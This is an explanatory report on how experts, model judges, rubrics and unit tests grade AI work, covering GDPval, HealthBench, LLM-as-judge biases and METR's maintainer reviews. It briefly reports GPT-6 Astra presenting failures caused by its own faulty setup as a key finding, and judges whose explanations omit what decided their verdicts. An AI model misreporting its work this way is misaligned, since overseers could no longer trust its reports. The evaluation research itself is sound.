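Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with experts rating its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. It did particularly well on appearance, such as slide layout. GPT-5 was particularly accurate and lost mainly because of formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files for layout and other mistakes before submitting them, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

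Some of that gain is a real improvement, because clients do not want reports full of black squares. But a single verdict combines appearance and accuracy, so it does not show how much weight the expert gave to each.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each pair of graders one point if they reached the same verdict, half a point if only one called a tie, and nothing if they preferred different deliverables. Pairs of experts scored 70.8% on average. They also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to imitate the experts, and it scored 65.7% against them.

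The five-point gap is larger than it looks, because tossing a coin would score 50%. A simple model gives a sense of the size. Suppose there are no ties, one deliverable in each pair really is better, and each expert spots it with the same probability a, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.708

This gives a ≈ 0.82. If the automated grader is right with probability b, it agrees with an expert with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Setting that to 0.657 gives b ≈ 0.74. On these assumptions, an expert picks the better deliverable about 82% of the time, the automated grader about 74%, and a majority vote of three experts about 92%.

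Experts agreed with each other most about the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that weak models' work is easier to tell from a professional's, but chance also raises agreement. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Two graders who picked it at random at that rate, with no ties, would agree 78% of the time, compared with 50% for a model that wins half its comparisons. Agreement therefore falls as models approach the professionals' level, even if the graders are as good as before.

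The researchers also asked more experts to rate work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. The experts judged it better than the professional's in about 23% of these second ratings, acceptable but weaker in roughly 48%, and unfit for use in about 29%. That last group includes about 3% that they considered catastrophic, a category for harmful or dangerously wrong work such as a mistaken diagnosis. In a win rate, all of these count equally as losses.

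Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert graders over the automated grader. The automated grader could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, partly because it had no internet access, and it agreed less with experts when grading OpenAI's own strong models.

### What newer GDPval scores mean

Scores rose quickly after the paper appeared. The Next Web (2026) reported in March that GPT-5.4 had matched or beaten professionals in 83% of comparisons, up from 70.9% for GPT-5.2. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) listed GPT-5.5 at 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%. These scores may reflect expert opinion less closely if they came from the automated grader rather than from experts.

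The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is too small to mean much by itself. With 220 tasks and one verdict on each, either score would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. Several verdicts per task would reduce that only somewhat, because the number of tasks would stay the same.

Grading mistakes also matter more at this level. If experts are right 82% of the time, a model that really beat the professional on every task would still lose 18% of individual verdicts. GPT-5.5 lost only 15%. Many of those losses may be wrong verdicts, as additional graders had already suggested for 23% of GPT-5's losses. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 wins every time, because GDPval counts ties as successes and experts judge large differences in quality more reliably than small ones.

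Patwardhan and colleagues expected GDPval to stay useful as models improved, because evaluators can compare a model's work with a stronger model's instead of a professional's. This avoids a ceiling on the score, but graders then have to choose between two deliverables that may both be better than what they would have produced. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a later model, does not list GDPval in its results tables.

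### Whether experts still catch the strongest models' mistakes

GPT-5.5 does far worse on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects that includes 3D design, architecture and video. Human evaluators compare a model's work with a paid freelancer's and decide whether a client would accept the model's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 6.3% of the projects. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 15.8%.

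Much of the difference from GDPval probably comes from the kinds of projects included. Epoch AI, a research institute, notes that the Remote Labor Index includes only projects whose output people can evaluate visually, while GDPval's deliverables are typically text or office files. A badly shaped 3D model is easier to notice than a bad assumption in a financial forecast. The low scores therefore show that people still catch visible faults in strong models' work, but they are weaker evidence that people catch faults hidden in an argument or a calculation.

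Even visible faults can take some effort to find. One client wanted a redesigned bathroom, with a floor plan and realistic pictures. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it should have been based on was crude and untextured. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but closer inspection showed that the prongs holding the stone were poorly made.

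The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge that opened the files in design software and compared them. The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as human graders did, but it put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, almost three times their figure. The Center attributes the error to the judge's difficulty operating the software.

Epoch AI's *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports how well models did tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Its rubrics set the same standard as for a human employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

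Graders may need technical knowledge to catch a model's mistakes. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed it. To find the mistake, someone had to look at the experiment's setup and know that a low output limit can cause empty answers.

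Newer models did not change the overall result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

Experts were still finding serious mistakes in the strongest models' work in late 2026. But these tests count only the mistakes that somebody found. Wen and colleagues knew the right answers, so they could also count the mistakes their graders missed, but nobody has an answer key for a research plan. An evaluator could partly measure how often experts miss mistakes by planting errors in good work and counting how many the experts find. Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones a strong model makes, so the real miss rate could be higher.

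### Why graders disagree

Two graders may disagree because one was careless, because one lacked the expertise to see a mistake, or because they have different tastes or values. An agreement rate such as GDPval's 70.8% does not separate these causes, though more money or time helps with some much more than with others.

Carelessness is the easiest source of grading error to reduce. Clark and colleagues rejected 18.6% of their participants for reasons such as copying text from the task instead of explaining a verdict. Hosking and colleagues checked for inattention by sometimes pairing a text with one that a model had written for a completely different request. Crowdworkers rated the mismatched text lower more than 97% of the time. Evaluators can remove careless graders with checks like this, pay bonuses for accuracy, and have several people grade the same output so that random slips cancel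 out.

Attention checks, combined verdicts and higher pay for correct answers do little about errors that attentive people share. Hosking's crowdworkers had passed the attention checks in the first experiment, and the researchers combined several people's verdicts on each text. Similar crowdworkers in the second experiment still trusted assertive texts too much. Wen's graders earned twice as much for a correct verdict on a passage question as for a wrong one, but still made many mistakes.

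Graders do better when they know the subject and have enough time to use that knowledge. Clark and colleagues' training experiment suggests that a few practice passages cannot replace either. In a trial run, Wen's programming graders wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, though they knew how to write more. GDPval's experts had years of experience and often spent more than an hour on one comparison. An evaluator can buy that kind of attention only if people with the right knowledge exist and are available. When a model works at the edge of a field, only a handful of people may have that knowledge, and they may need days to check one result.

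When graders disagree over taste, neither has to be wrong. Two architects can agree on every measurement in a pair of floor plans and still prefer different ones. The same problem occurs in software, where maintainers of open-source projects have rejected human-written code that their own projects had already accepted. For advice, values matter more. Two doctors who understand the medicine equally well may disagree about whether a model should give a frightened patient the full list of risks or start with reassurance.

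The 82% figure for GDPval's experts can also be read this way. Suppose neither deliverable is objectively better, but 82% of the profession prefers one of them. Two randomly chosen experts would agree 70.8% of the time, and a majority of three would pick the more popular deliverable 92% of the time. Hiring more graders would measure the split more precisely but would not change it.

When graders differ in taste, the evaluator has to decide whose preferences count. Hong and colleagues could call a chart by Fable 5.1 too cluttered by comparing it with examples of Epoch's house style, because Epoch had already decided what its charts should look like. A detailed rubric can also get graders to agree because it sets the preferences in advance, but a customer with different tastes may disagree with every score.

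When two graders disagree, researchers can show each one the other's reasons to find out whether one missed an error or the two differ in taste. If an accountant changes their verdict after learning that a spreadsheet adds up the wrong column, the first verdict was a mistake that more time might have prevented. If both accountants had noticed the same untidy layout and only one minded it, more time would not have helped. GDPval's experts wrote detailed reasons for their choices, so researchers could run this test on the comparisons where the experts disagreed.

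## Experiments on language models as judges

Language models can judge output much faster and more cheaply than experts like GDPval's, so developers now leave a lot of grading to models. How far developers can trust these judgments depends on the model, what they ask it, and how they check its answers.

### How a model judge reaches a verdict

Most model judges are ordinary language models with a grading prompt. A script fills a template with the question, the answers and the instructions, sends it to the model, and extracts the verdict from the reply. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical template. It contains a statement that the model is an expert evaluator, a question with two responses, and an instruction to choose the better one, "considering correctness and clarity." The model must return the number of the better response and a brief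 reason.

A judge can also score one answer at a time, say out of ten, or compare an answer with a reference solution in the prompt. Its scores can conflict with its choices between pairs of answers. Feng and colleagues, who built a test suite for judges called SAGE, had GPT-5-Chat compare similar answers in pairs and also score them one by one. The two methods agreed on only 42% of pairs, and they agreed less often for the other judges tested.

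Judges often favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, so careful evaluators ask for each verdict twice, with the answers in opposite orders. Under a strict rule, an answer wins only if it wins both times, and a split verdict counts as a tie. Some evaluators instead randomize the order and ask for only one verdict per comparison. Over many questions, the bias then doesn't favor any one model, but the individual verdicts it affects are still wrong.

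A judge can also contradict itself on an identical prompt, because a model picks its words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. Averaging several runs reduces this noise. Averaging several different models can also cancel out errors that only one of them makes, but not errors they share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

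### Where the method started

The use of language models as judges spread after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's verdicts with people's. The researchers wrote 80 questions in categories such as writing, math and coding, each with a follow-up, and collected answers from six models. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers in pairs.

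On the opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures exclude comparisons in which either side called a tie or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. Such cases made up more than a third of GPT-4's comparisons with people, and including them lowers the figures to 66% and 63%. Agreement rose from about 70% when the two models being compared were closely matched to nearly 100% when they were very unequal.

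Zheng and colleagues also named the biases that later researchers have kept testing. All of the judges they used are now obsolete, so the numbers are history:

- **Position.** Each judge compared two similar answers, both by GPT-3.5, in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%. When they were inconsistent, they usually favored the first answer.
- **Length.** The researchers padded 23 answers by repeating a list in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.
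- **Own output.** Compared with human verdicts, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, and the researchers had too little data to say whether the bias was real.

GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to math problems in 14 of 20 trials, and could be misled even on problems it was able to solve. When it first solved each problem itself and then graded with that solution in the prompt, it accepted only 3 of 20. Putting a solution in the grading prompt is still good advice for any task that has one.

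### What 21 newer judges did

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models from nine providers. The models ranged from GPT-4o and small open ones to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The researchers used three benchmarks:

- MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons that people had already judged by preference
- JudgeBench, with 350 items whose labels record which answer is objectively correct
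- RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer

The experiments also used three protocols. One compared a single verdict per item with the human label, another repeated each judgment three to five times in both orders, and the third audited bias toward position and length.

On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human label 79% to 85% of the time, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's raw agreement was 33.8 to 41.3 points higher than its kappa. The gap averaged about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

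Ties probably explain much of the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, which Norman and colleagues attribute to chance. Their raw figure leaves out comparisons people called ties, while their kappa appears to include them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had 84.9% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51. With only two equally common verdicts, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70. If ties are a third equally common verdict, chance agreement is one in three, and a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to raw agreement of about 67%. That is close to the 66% Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included.

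On these assumptions, correcting for chance accounts for about 15 of Gemini's 34 points. The rest comes from cases that people or the judge rated as ties. A developer who reads that a judge has "85% agreement with humans" should therefore ask how ties were handled, since close calls are common when the models being compared are about equally good.

The judges' rankings varied greatly between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but fell 14 places on JudgeBench by the paper's headline count. Eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places between benchmarks, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top four on all three benchmarks.

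MT-Bench barely separates the judges, so tiny differences decide their order. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a kappa of 0.45 on MT-Bench, and GPT-5.4, from 2026, had 0.46. On JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can tell right answers from wrong ones, they scored 0.31 and 0.61. Newer judges have become much better at this, but the improvement hardly shows on MT-Bench, which compares their choices with the preferences of people who often disagreed with each other. A developer choosing a judge for factual answers would learn little from its MT-Bench score.

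Position bias has nearly disappeared in some judges and remains severe in others. On JudgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed about 2% of their verdicts when the answers swapped places, while GPT-4o-mini changed 38% and Qwen 3 8B, a small Alibaba model, changed 37%. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge in the study, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1. It gave almost the same verdicts every time, including those that depended on the order of the answers, so rerunning it without swapping them would not have revealed the bias.

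Length bias, by contrast, had almost vanished. The correlation between an answer's extra length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 models. Norman and colleagues warn, however, that they used only one prompt and one measure. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight models rank answers to doctors' questions and found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher out of eight on average, even after allowing for which model wrote it. Longer medical answers may be more complete, so this doesn't prove a bias, but evaluators who ask for completeness can't assume that length no longer matters.

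To make the comparison fair, Norman and colleagues turned off or minimized reasoning in models that normally reason at length before answering. Some of these judges might do better if allowed to reason more.

### Judges that favor their own answers

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that many tests of self-preference confuse bias with quality. A judge that always ranks its own answers above a much weaker model's looks biased in these tests, even if every ranking is correct.

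Ansari and colleagues avoided this problem by having different models judge the same answer. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen series, answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote them. The researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer.

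All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The gap was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which placed its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges placed them at about 4.7, near the middle of the list. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors', but its gap was only one place because the other judges already ranked its answers second on average. The two Qwen models also favored themselves, although they usually ranked their own answers near the bottom.

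The bias was smaller in conversations with a simulated patient, between 0.5 and 0.6 places. Judges also ranked answers from their own company's other model too highly, so replacing a judge with that model may not remove the bias.

Doctors had not finished rating the answers, so nobody yet knows which judges were right. A model's own answers may have real merits that the other models' ratings don't reflect. Even so, the choice of judge could decide which model wins a close comparison, and the warning Zheng and colleagues raised in 2023 now looks better supported.

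Hiding authors' names does little to prevent self-preference, since the judges in this experiment showed it without seeing any names. When the researchers revealed the names for 200 questions, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The bias probably comes from the writing. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the writing by having ten models choose story requirements from a shared list and then judge each other's choices. Self-preference disappeared when names were hidden. When choices were labeled, judges scored those labeled as their own higher and those labeled as another model's lower, whether or not the labels were true. Evaluators therefore have good reason to hide names, but they also need judges from several companies.

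### Labels, blank lines and other irrelevant details

Marioriyad and colleagues tested how other labels affect a judge's choices, and whether the judge mentions the labels when it explains them. They had six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, judge 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. They labeled each text with an invented fact, such as its date or its author's education, then swapped the labels within each pair and measured how much the judge's choices changed.

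When one story was dated 2025 and the other 1950, swapping the dates shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices between them by 71 percentage points, but none of its explanations mentioned the dates. Labeling authors as educated or uneducated shifted Qwen3-235B's choices between stories by 74 points, and 13% of its explanations mentioned education. Labels for gender and ethnicity had little effect.

A recent date can be a fair reason to trust an explanation of a scientific fact, but it's a poor reason to prefer a story. Yet the judges relied on the labels more for stories, and mentioned them less (2% of the time on average, compared with 10% for factual answers). Evaluators can easily remove such labels, but it's harder to check a judge by reading its explanations, because they may leave out what decided the verdict.

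Irrelevant details can also be part of the answer itself. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool from the research organization RAND that makes small changes to answers and checks whether the judge reacts correctly. The score should stay the same when the tool adds blank lines or paraphrases an answer, but it should change when the tool rewrites the answer to break the rubric.

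The researchers used the tool to test four judges from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks, and no judge was reliable on all four benchmarks. On two of the three benchmarks where they altered the layout, extra spaces and blank lines caused more errors than paraphrasing did. They also edited 16 records of an agent's work to show the agent breaking a rule. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14 of the violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11.

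The samples were small enough that, on three of the benchmarks, each test used ten answers and a single verdict could change a judge's score by ten percentage points. Judges did worst on student essays, where they had to match a mark from 1 to 6 exactly. Gemini did so for only 40% of the paraphrased essays, but its average error across the essay tests was about a third of a point. The tool is more useful for cheaply checking a particular judge and prompt than for ranking judges.

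### Consistent judges can still be wrong

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small models that people can run on their own computers, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model scored 300 short answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times to 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen to 92.3%.

Nine people scored the same answers and agreed almost perfectly (an average correlation of 0.97), but the judges' correlations with the human average were only 0.28 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen. Llama's scores were 23 points too high on average, and on math its correlation with people was close to zero. All the answers came from a version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, so the experiment is weak evidence about the best judges. But it shows that repeatable scores can mislead someone who picks a small judge because it is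 free and private.

Several judges can also agree for reasons that have little to do with quality. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges scored legal analyses for comprehensiveness. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.41 among the model judges and 0.09 among three human graders. Each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human average, at 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that the judges share a pattern of their own. That may be right, but the human graders barely agreed with each other, so their average is a poor standard for assessing the judges.

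Feng and colleagues designed SAGE for cases like this, where human labels are missing or doubtful. It has 650 questions with six answers each, giving 15 pairs per question, and a judge compares every pair in both orders. SAGE measures how often the judge's verdict changes with the order, and how many verdicts would need to change to make its preferences logically consistent. For example, a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A must be wrong at least once.

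In the easy version, the six answers came from models of very different strength. Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 7% of pairs and GPT-5-Chat on 14%. In the hard version, one model wrote all six answers, and the rates rose to 25% and 44%. This is a problem for developers who use a judge to pick the best of several attempts by the same model.

Judges with more contradictions also made more mistakes on the questions with human labels (the rank correlation was 0.88). SAGE can expose a bad judge, but it cannot prove that a consistent one is good, because a program that always chose the longer answer would pass the test perfectly.

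Human graders were inconsistent on 15% of the easy pairs and 33% of the hard ones. A different person judged each order, so these figures include disagreement between people and aren't directly comparable.

Feng and colleagues also tested ways to make judges more consistent. Panels of three different models were 2% to 15% less inconsistent than their best member. Having copies of one model debate usually increased inconsistency, and more than doubled it on easy pairs for a small Qwen judge. A simpler change worked better. Having a judge first write a rubric for each question and then apply it to every pair reduced its inconsistency on the hard pairs by 16%.

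### How HealthBench grades with rubrics

A judge's own rubric may still reward the wrong things, so some benchmark developers pay experts to write one. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, and *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. The work took 11 months, according to *Health-SCORE* (2026).

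Each conversation has its own criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not contain. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used 3,611 of the conversations, which had a median of 12 criteria each. About 30% of the criteria were negative. In the paper's two examples, an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one.

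GPT-4.1 reads the answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. The score is the total for the criteria the answer meets, divided by the highest possible total. Suppose someone who takes warfarin has a cold, missed yesterday's dose, and asks what to do. The table combines the two real criteria with three invented ones.

| Criterion | Points | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections | +7 | met | met |
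| Lists the warning signs of bleeding | +5 | met | not met |
| Warns that some cold medicines interact with warfarin | +4 | met | met |
| Says when to see a doctor about the cold | +4 | met | not met |
| Recommends a double dose of warfarin | −8 | met | not met |
| **Score** | out of 20 | 12, or 60% | 11, or 55% |

The long answer wins even though it gives dangerous advice, because its other points make up for the penalty. A benchmark can avoid this by making some criteria compulsory or by reporting harmful advice separately. Agnoli and colleagues reported it separately when they used the rubrics to grade Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The summaries earned 38.2% of all available points, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Where the physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries contained one.

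### How well the HealthBench grader matches physicians

OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's verdicts against physicians' using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight. In October 2026 Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 examples that physicians had graded. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against each other.

As with GDPval's experts, two doctors who make independent mistakes agree with each other less often than either is right. If macro-F1 behaves roughly like an agreement rate, we would expect a grader about as accurate as a single doctor to score around 0.707. GPT-4.1's score therefore doesn't show that it grades better than a panel of doctors.

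The same effect can inflate a judge's correlation with human scores. In *EuroExec* (2026), a judge's scores for executive decision tasks correlated better with human scores than different people's scores did with each other. The judge had overrated the best models and underrated the worst, and that exaggerated spread raised the correlation.

The physicians' check also covered only 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, not the thousands written for a single conversation. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that 94.1% of the cases had exactly two physician graders, so when they disagreed there was usually no majority to settle it. HealthBench's developers had refined the criteria to suit the grading model, according to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, so the same model may do worse with a rubric that nobody has tuned for it.

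Later benchmarks suggest that a good judge with concrete criteria can do better. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, the judge scored 0.826 on average against two groups of physicians, over 82,500 decisions per group. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol sorted answers to factual questions into three categories and reached a kappa of 0.82 to 0.88 with human graders. It also ranked four leading models in the same order as people.

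### What rubrics fix and what they leave out

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that rubrics make grading easier to interpret, harder to distort and more useful for improving a model. The evidence is strong for criteria that name something a grader can look for.

In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), each of ten medical consultations had two patient actors who graded it. Their rankings of the doctors and AI systems agreed closely on the total rubric score (0.915, where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on whether the doctor explained things clearly and addressed the patient's concerns.

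Model judges also have trouble grading qualities such as clarity. *DischargeBench* (2026) tested models that explain care instructions to patients leaving the hospital. On one checklist, its judge agreed with physicians at a kappa of 0.60, not far below the 0.69 between physicians. But neither the judge nor the physicians could reliably rank conversations by clarity. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists words such as "clear," "appropriate" and "comprehensive" as a source of unreliable grading unless the rubric defines them. Evaluators can replace "clear" with "defines every medical term," which is easier to check, but an answer can define every term and still confuse the patient.

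Rubrics do little to reduce self-preference. In the experiment by Ansari and colleagues, judges favored their own answers by 1.22 places with five written criteria and by 1.26 places with none. The criteria were broad, such as accuracy and usefulness, so narrower ones might have helped. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which Ansari and colleagues cite, found that the bias persists even when every criterion is an objective yes-or-no question.

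A rubric also depends on the judgment of whoever wrote it. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench gives no clear reason for including one point rather than another, or for each point's weight. A newer version, HealthBench Professional, offers some reassurance about the content. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, used a model and manual checks to compare the benchmark's 985 clinical criteria with medical guidelines, which supported 881 (89%) and contradicted 28. This doesn't settle the weights, since medical guidelines rarely specify how many points a warning should be worth.

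Rubrics with many positive criteria can also reward length, because a longer answer has more chances to earn points. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), HealthBench Professional therefore adjusts its scores for response length. Without this adjustment, a developer could raise a model's score by having it mention everything that might be relevant, even when that isn't what a worried patient needs.

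*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports the most awkward result for supporters of detailed rubrics. When judges graded the same answers to the same questions, their reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric, which included an official answer, and 0.888 with the official answer alone. The judges also agreed much more on questions with a rubric than on essays without one, but that comparison is weaker because some of the difference may come from the essays being similar in quality.

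So on those questions the criteria added almost nothing, and most of the benefit came from telling the judge the right answer. That also explains why small, cheap judges could grade nearly as well as large ones. Essays and research plans usually have no official answer, so the judge has to work out for itself what a good response would be, and its own ability matters again.

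## Comparisons of automatic tests with expert review

Unit tests provide a nearly official standard for whether code is correct, but developers also need to be able to read, fix and extend the code. Researchers can therefore check how far to trust the test scores by having people who would have to maintain the same code score it too.

### Working code that still needed fixing

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, compared automatic tests with expert review in August 2025. It had recently found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though models were doing well on coding benchmarks. METR's *Research Update* examined whether the way benchmarks score code might partly explain this discrepancy.

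The researchers took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis. The projects' own developers had taken 20 minutes to four hours on each task and had written unit tests for their solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working as an agent, attempted the tasks without seeing those tests. The researchers excluded runs in which it had found the human solution online. In the remaining runs, its code passed all the tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

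The researchers then picked one run per task at random and reviewed 15 of them by hand. They judged that none of the 15 had produced code that the project could merge (add to its official version) without substantial extra work.

| Problem found in review | 11 runs that failed the tests | 4 runs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
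| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

The tests were fairly good at detecting whether the core function worked, since it was wrong in every run that failed them and in only one that passed. They gave little information about anything else. METR's staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish the code that had passed, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the tasks had taken the original developers. These estimates are rough, and the staff who made them did not maintain either project.

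Only four runs passed the tests, so the finding that none was good enough to merge is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If half of all test-passing runs were good enough, a random sample of four would still contain no good ones about 6% of the time. Both projects are large and strict about documentation, so the maintainers of a small private program might have accepted some of this code.

### What maintainers accepted

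In March 2026, METR published a larger comparison, this time with maintainers, who decide what an open-source project accepts. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. An agent has to solve each problem by changing the project's code, and the benchmark checks the change with tests from the human solution.

Four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They worked in GitHub, as they would with ordinary contributions, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. The researchers asked them to overlook missing tests, which favored the models.

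Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to find out whether the tests reject good work. The tests rejected a valid solution on only one of 27 problems, so METR assumed in its main analysis that maintainers would turn down any change that failed them.

Maintainers also grade inconsistently. To measure how strict they were, the researchers mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 50%, which means they accept its changes half as often as the human-written ones.

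After this adjustment, maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of problems, while maintainers accepted about 23% of their solutions, or 33% after adjustment. METR therefore says that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

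The adjustment is the Rogan–Gladen correction with s = 0.68 and f = 0. It assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change, and that they reject good changes by models at the same rate as good changes by people. If they accepted 10% of bad changes, a raw rate of 34% would become (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or 41%, instead of 50%. The adjusted scores could also be too low for the models, because maintainers may have recognized some of the human changes and been easier on them.

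The 68% figure is based on 47 changes, so it has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's error bars leave out. Even if the true figure were 55%, the models' average adjusted score would be about 41%, still some 16 points below their score on the tests.

Maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being ready. They rated the human-written changes 90% ready on average, so their objections to human code were often about finishing touches. When the researchers counted any change rated above 80% as a success, the gap between the tests and the maintainers was very similar. Objections to finishing touches therefore can't explain most of the gap.

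The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its code passed without solving the problem. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's code only slightly more often than 3.7 Sonnet's, though many of its failures were now only about code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

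These differences could distort rankings. If we treat the adjusted acceptance rate as the truth, the tests pass nearly all good changes and about 36% of bad ones on average. They probably pass a larger share of bad changes from a model whose code often works but is unpleasant to maintain, which could rank that model above a better one.

It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score (standard error 5.5). Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was only 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). The gap widened on Sphinx and appeared to narrow on scikit-learn. METR calls this weak evidence, and the models in the study are now more than a year old.

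### Time horizons

METR is better known for measuring a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-4's is about four minutes. METR publishes the results on a web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which people in AI policy often cite as evidence of how fast AI is improving.

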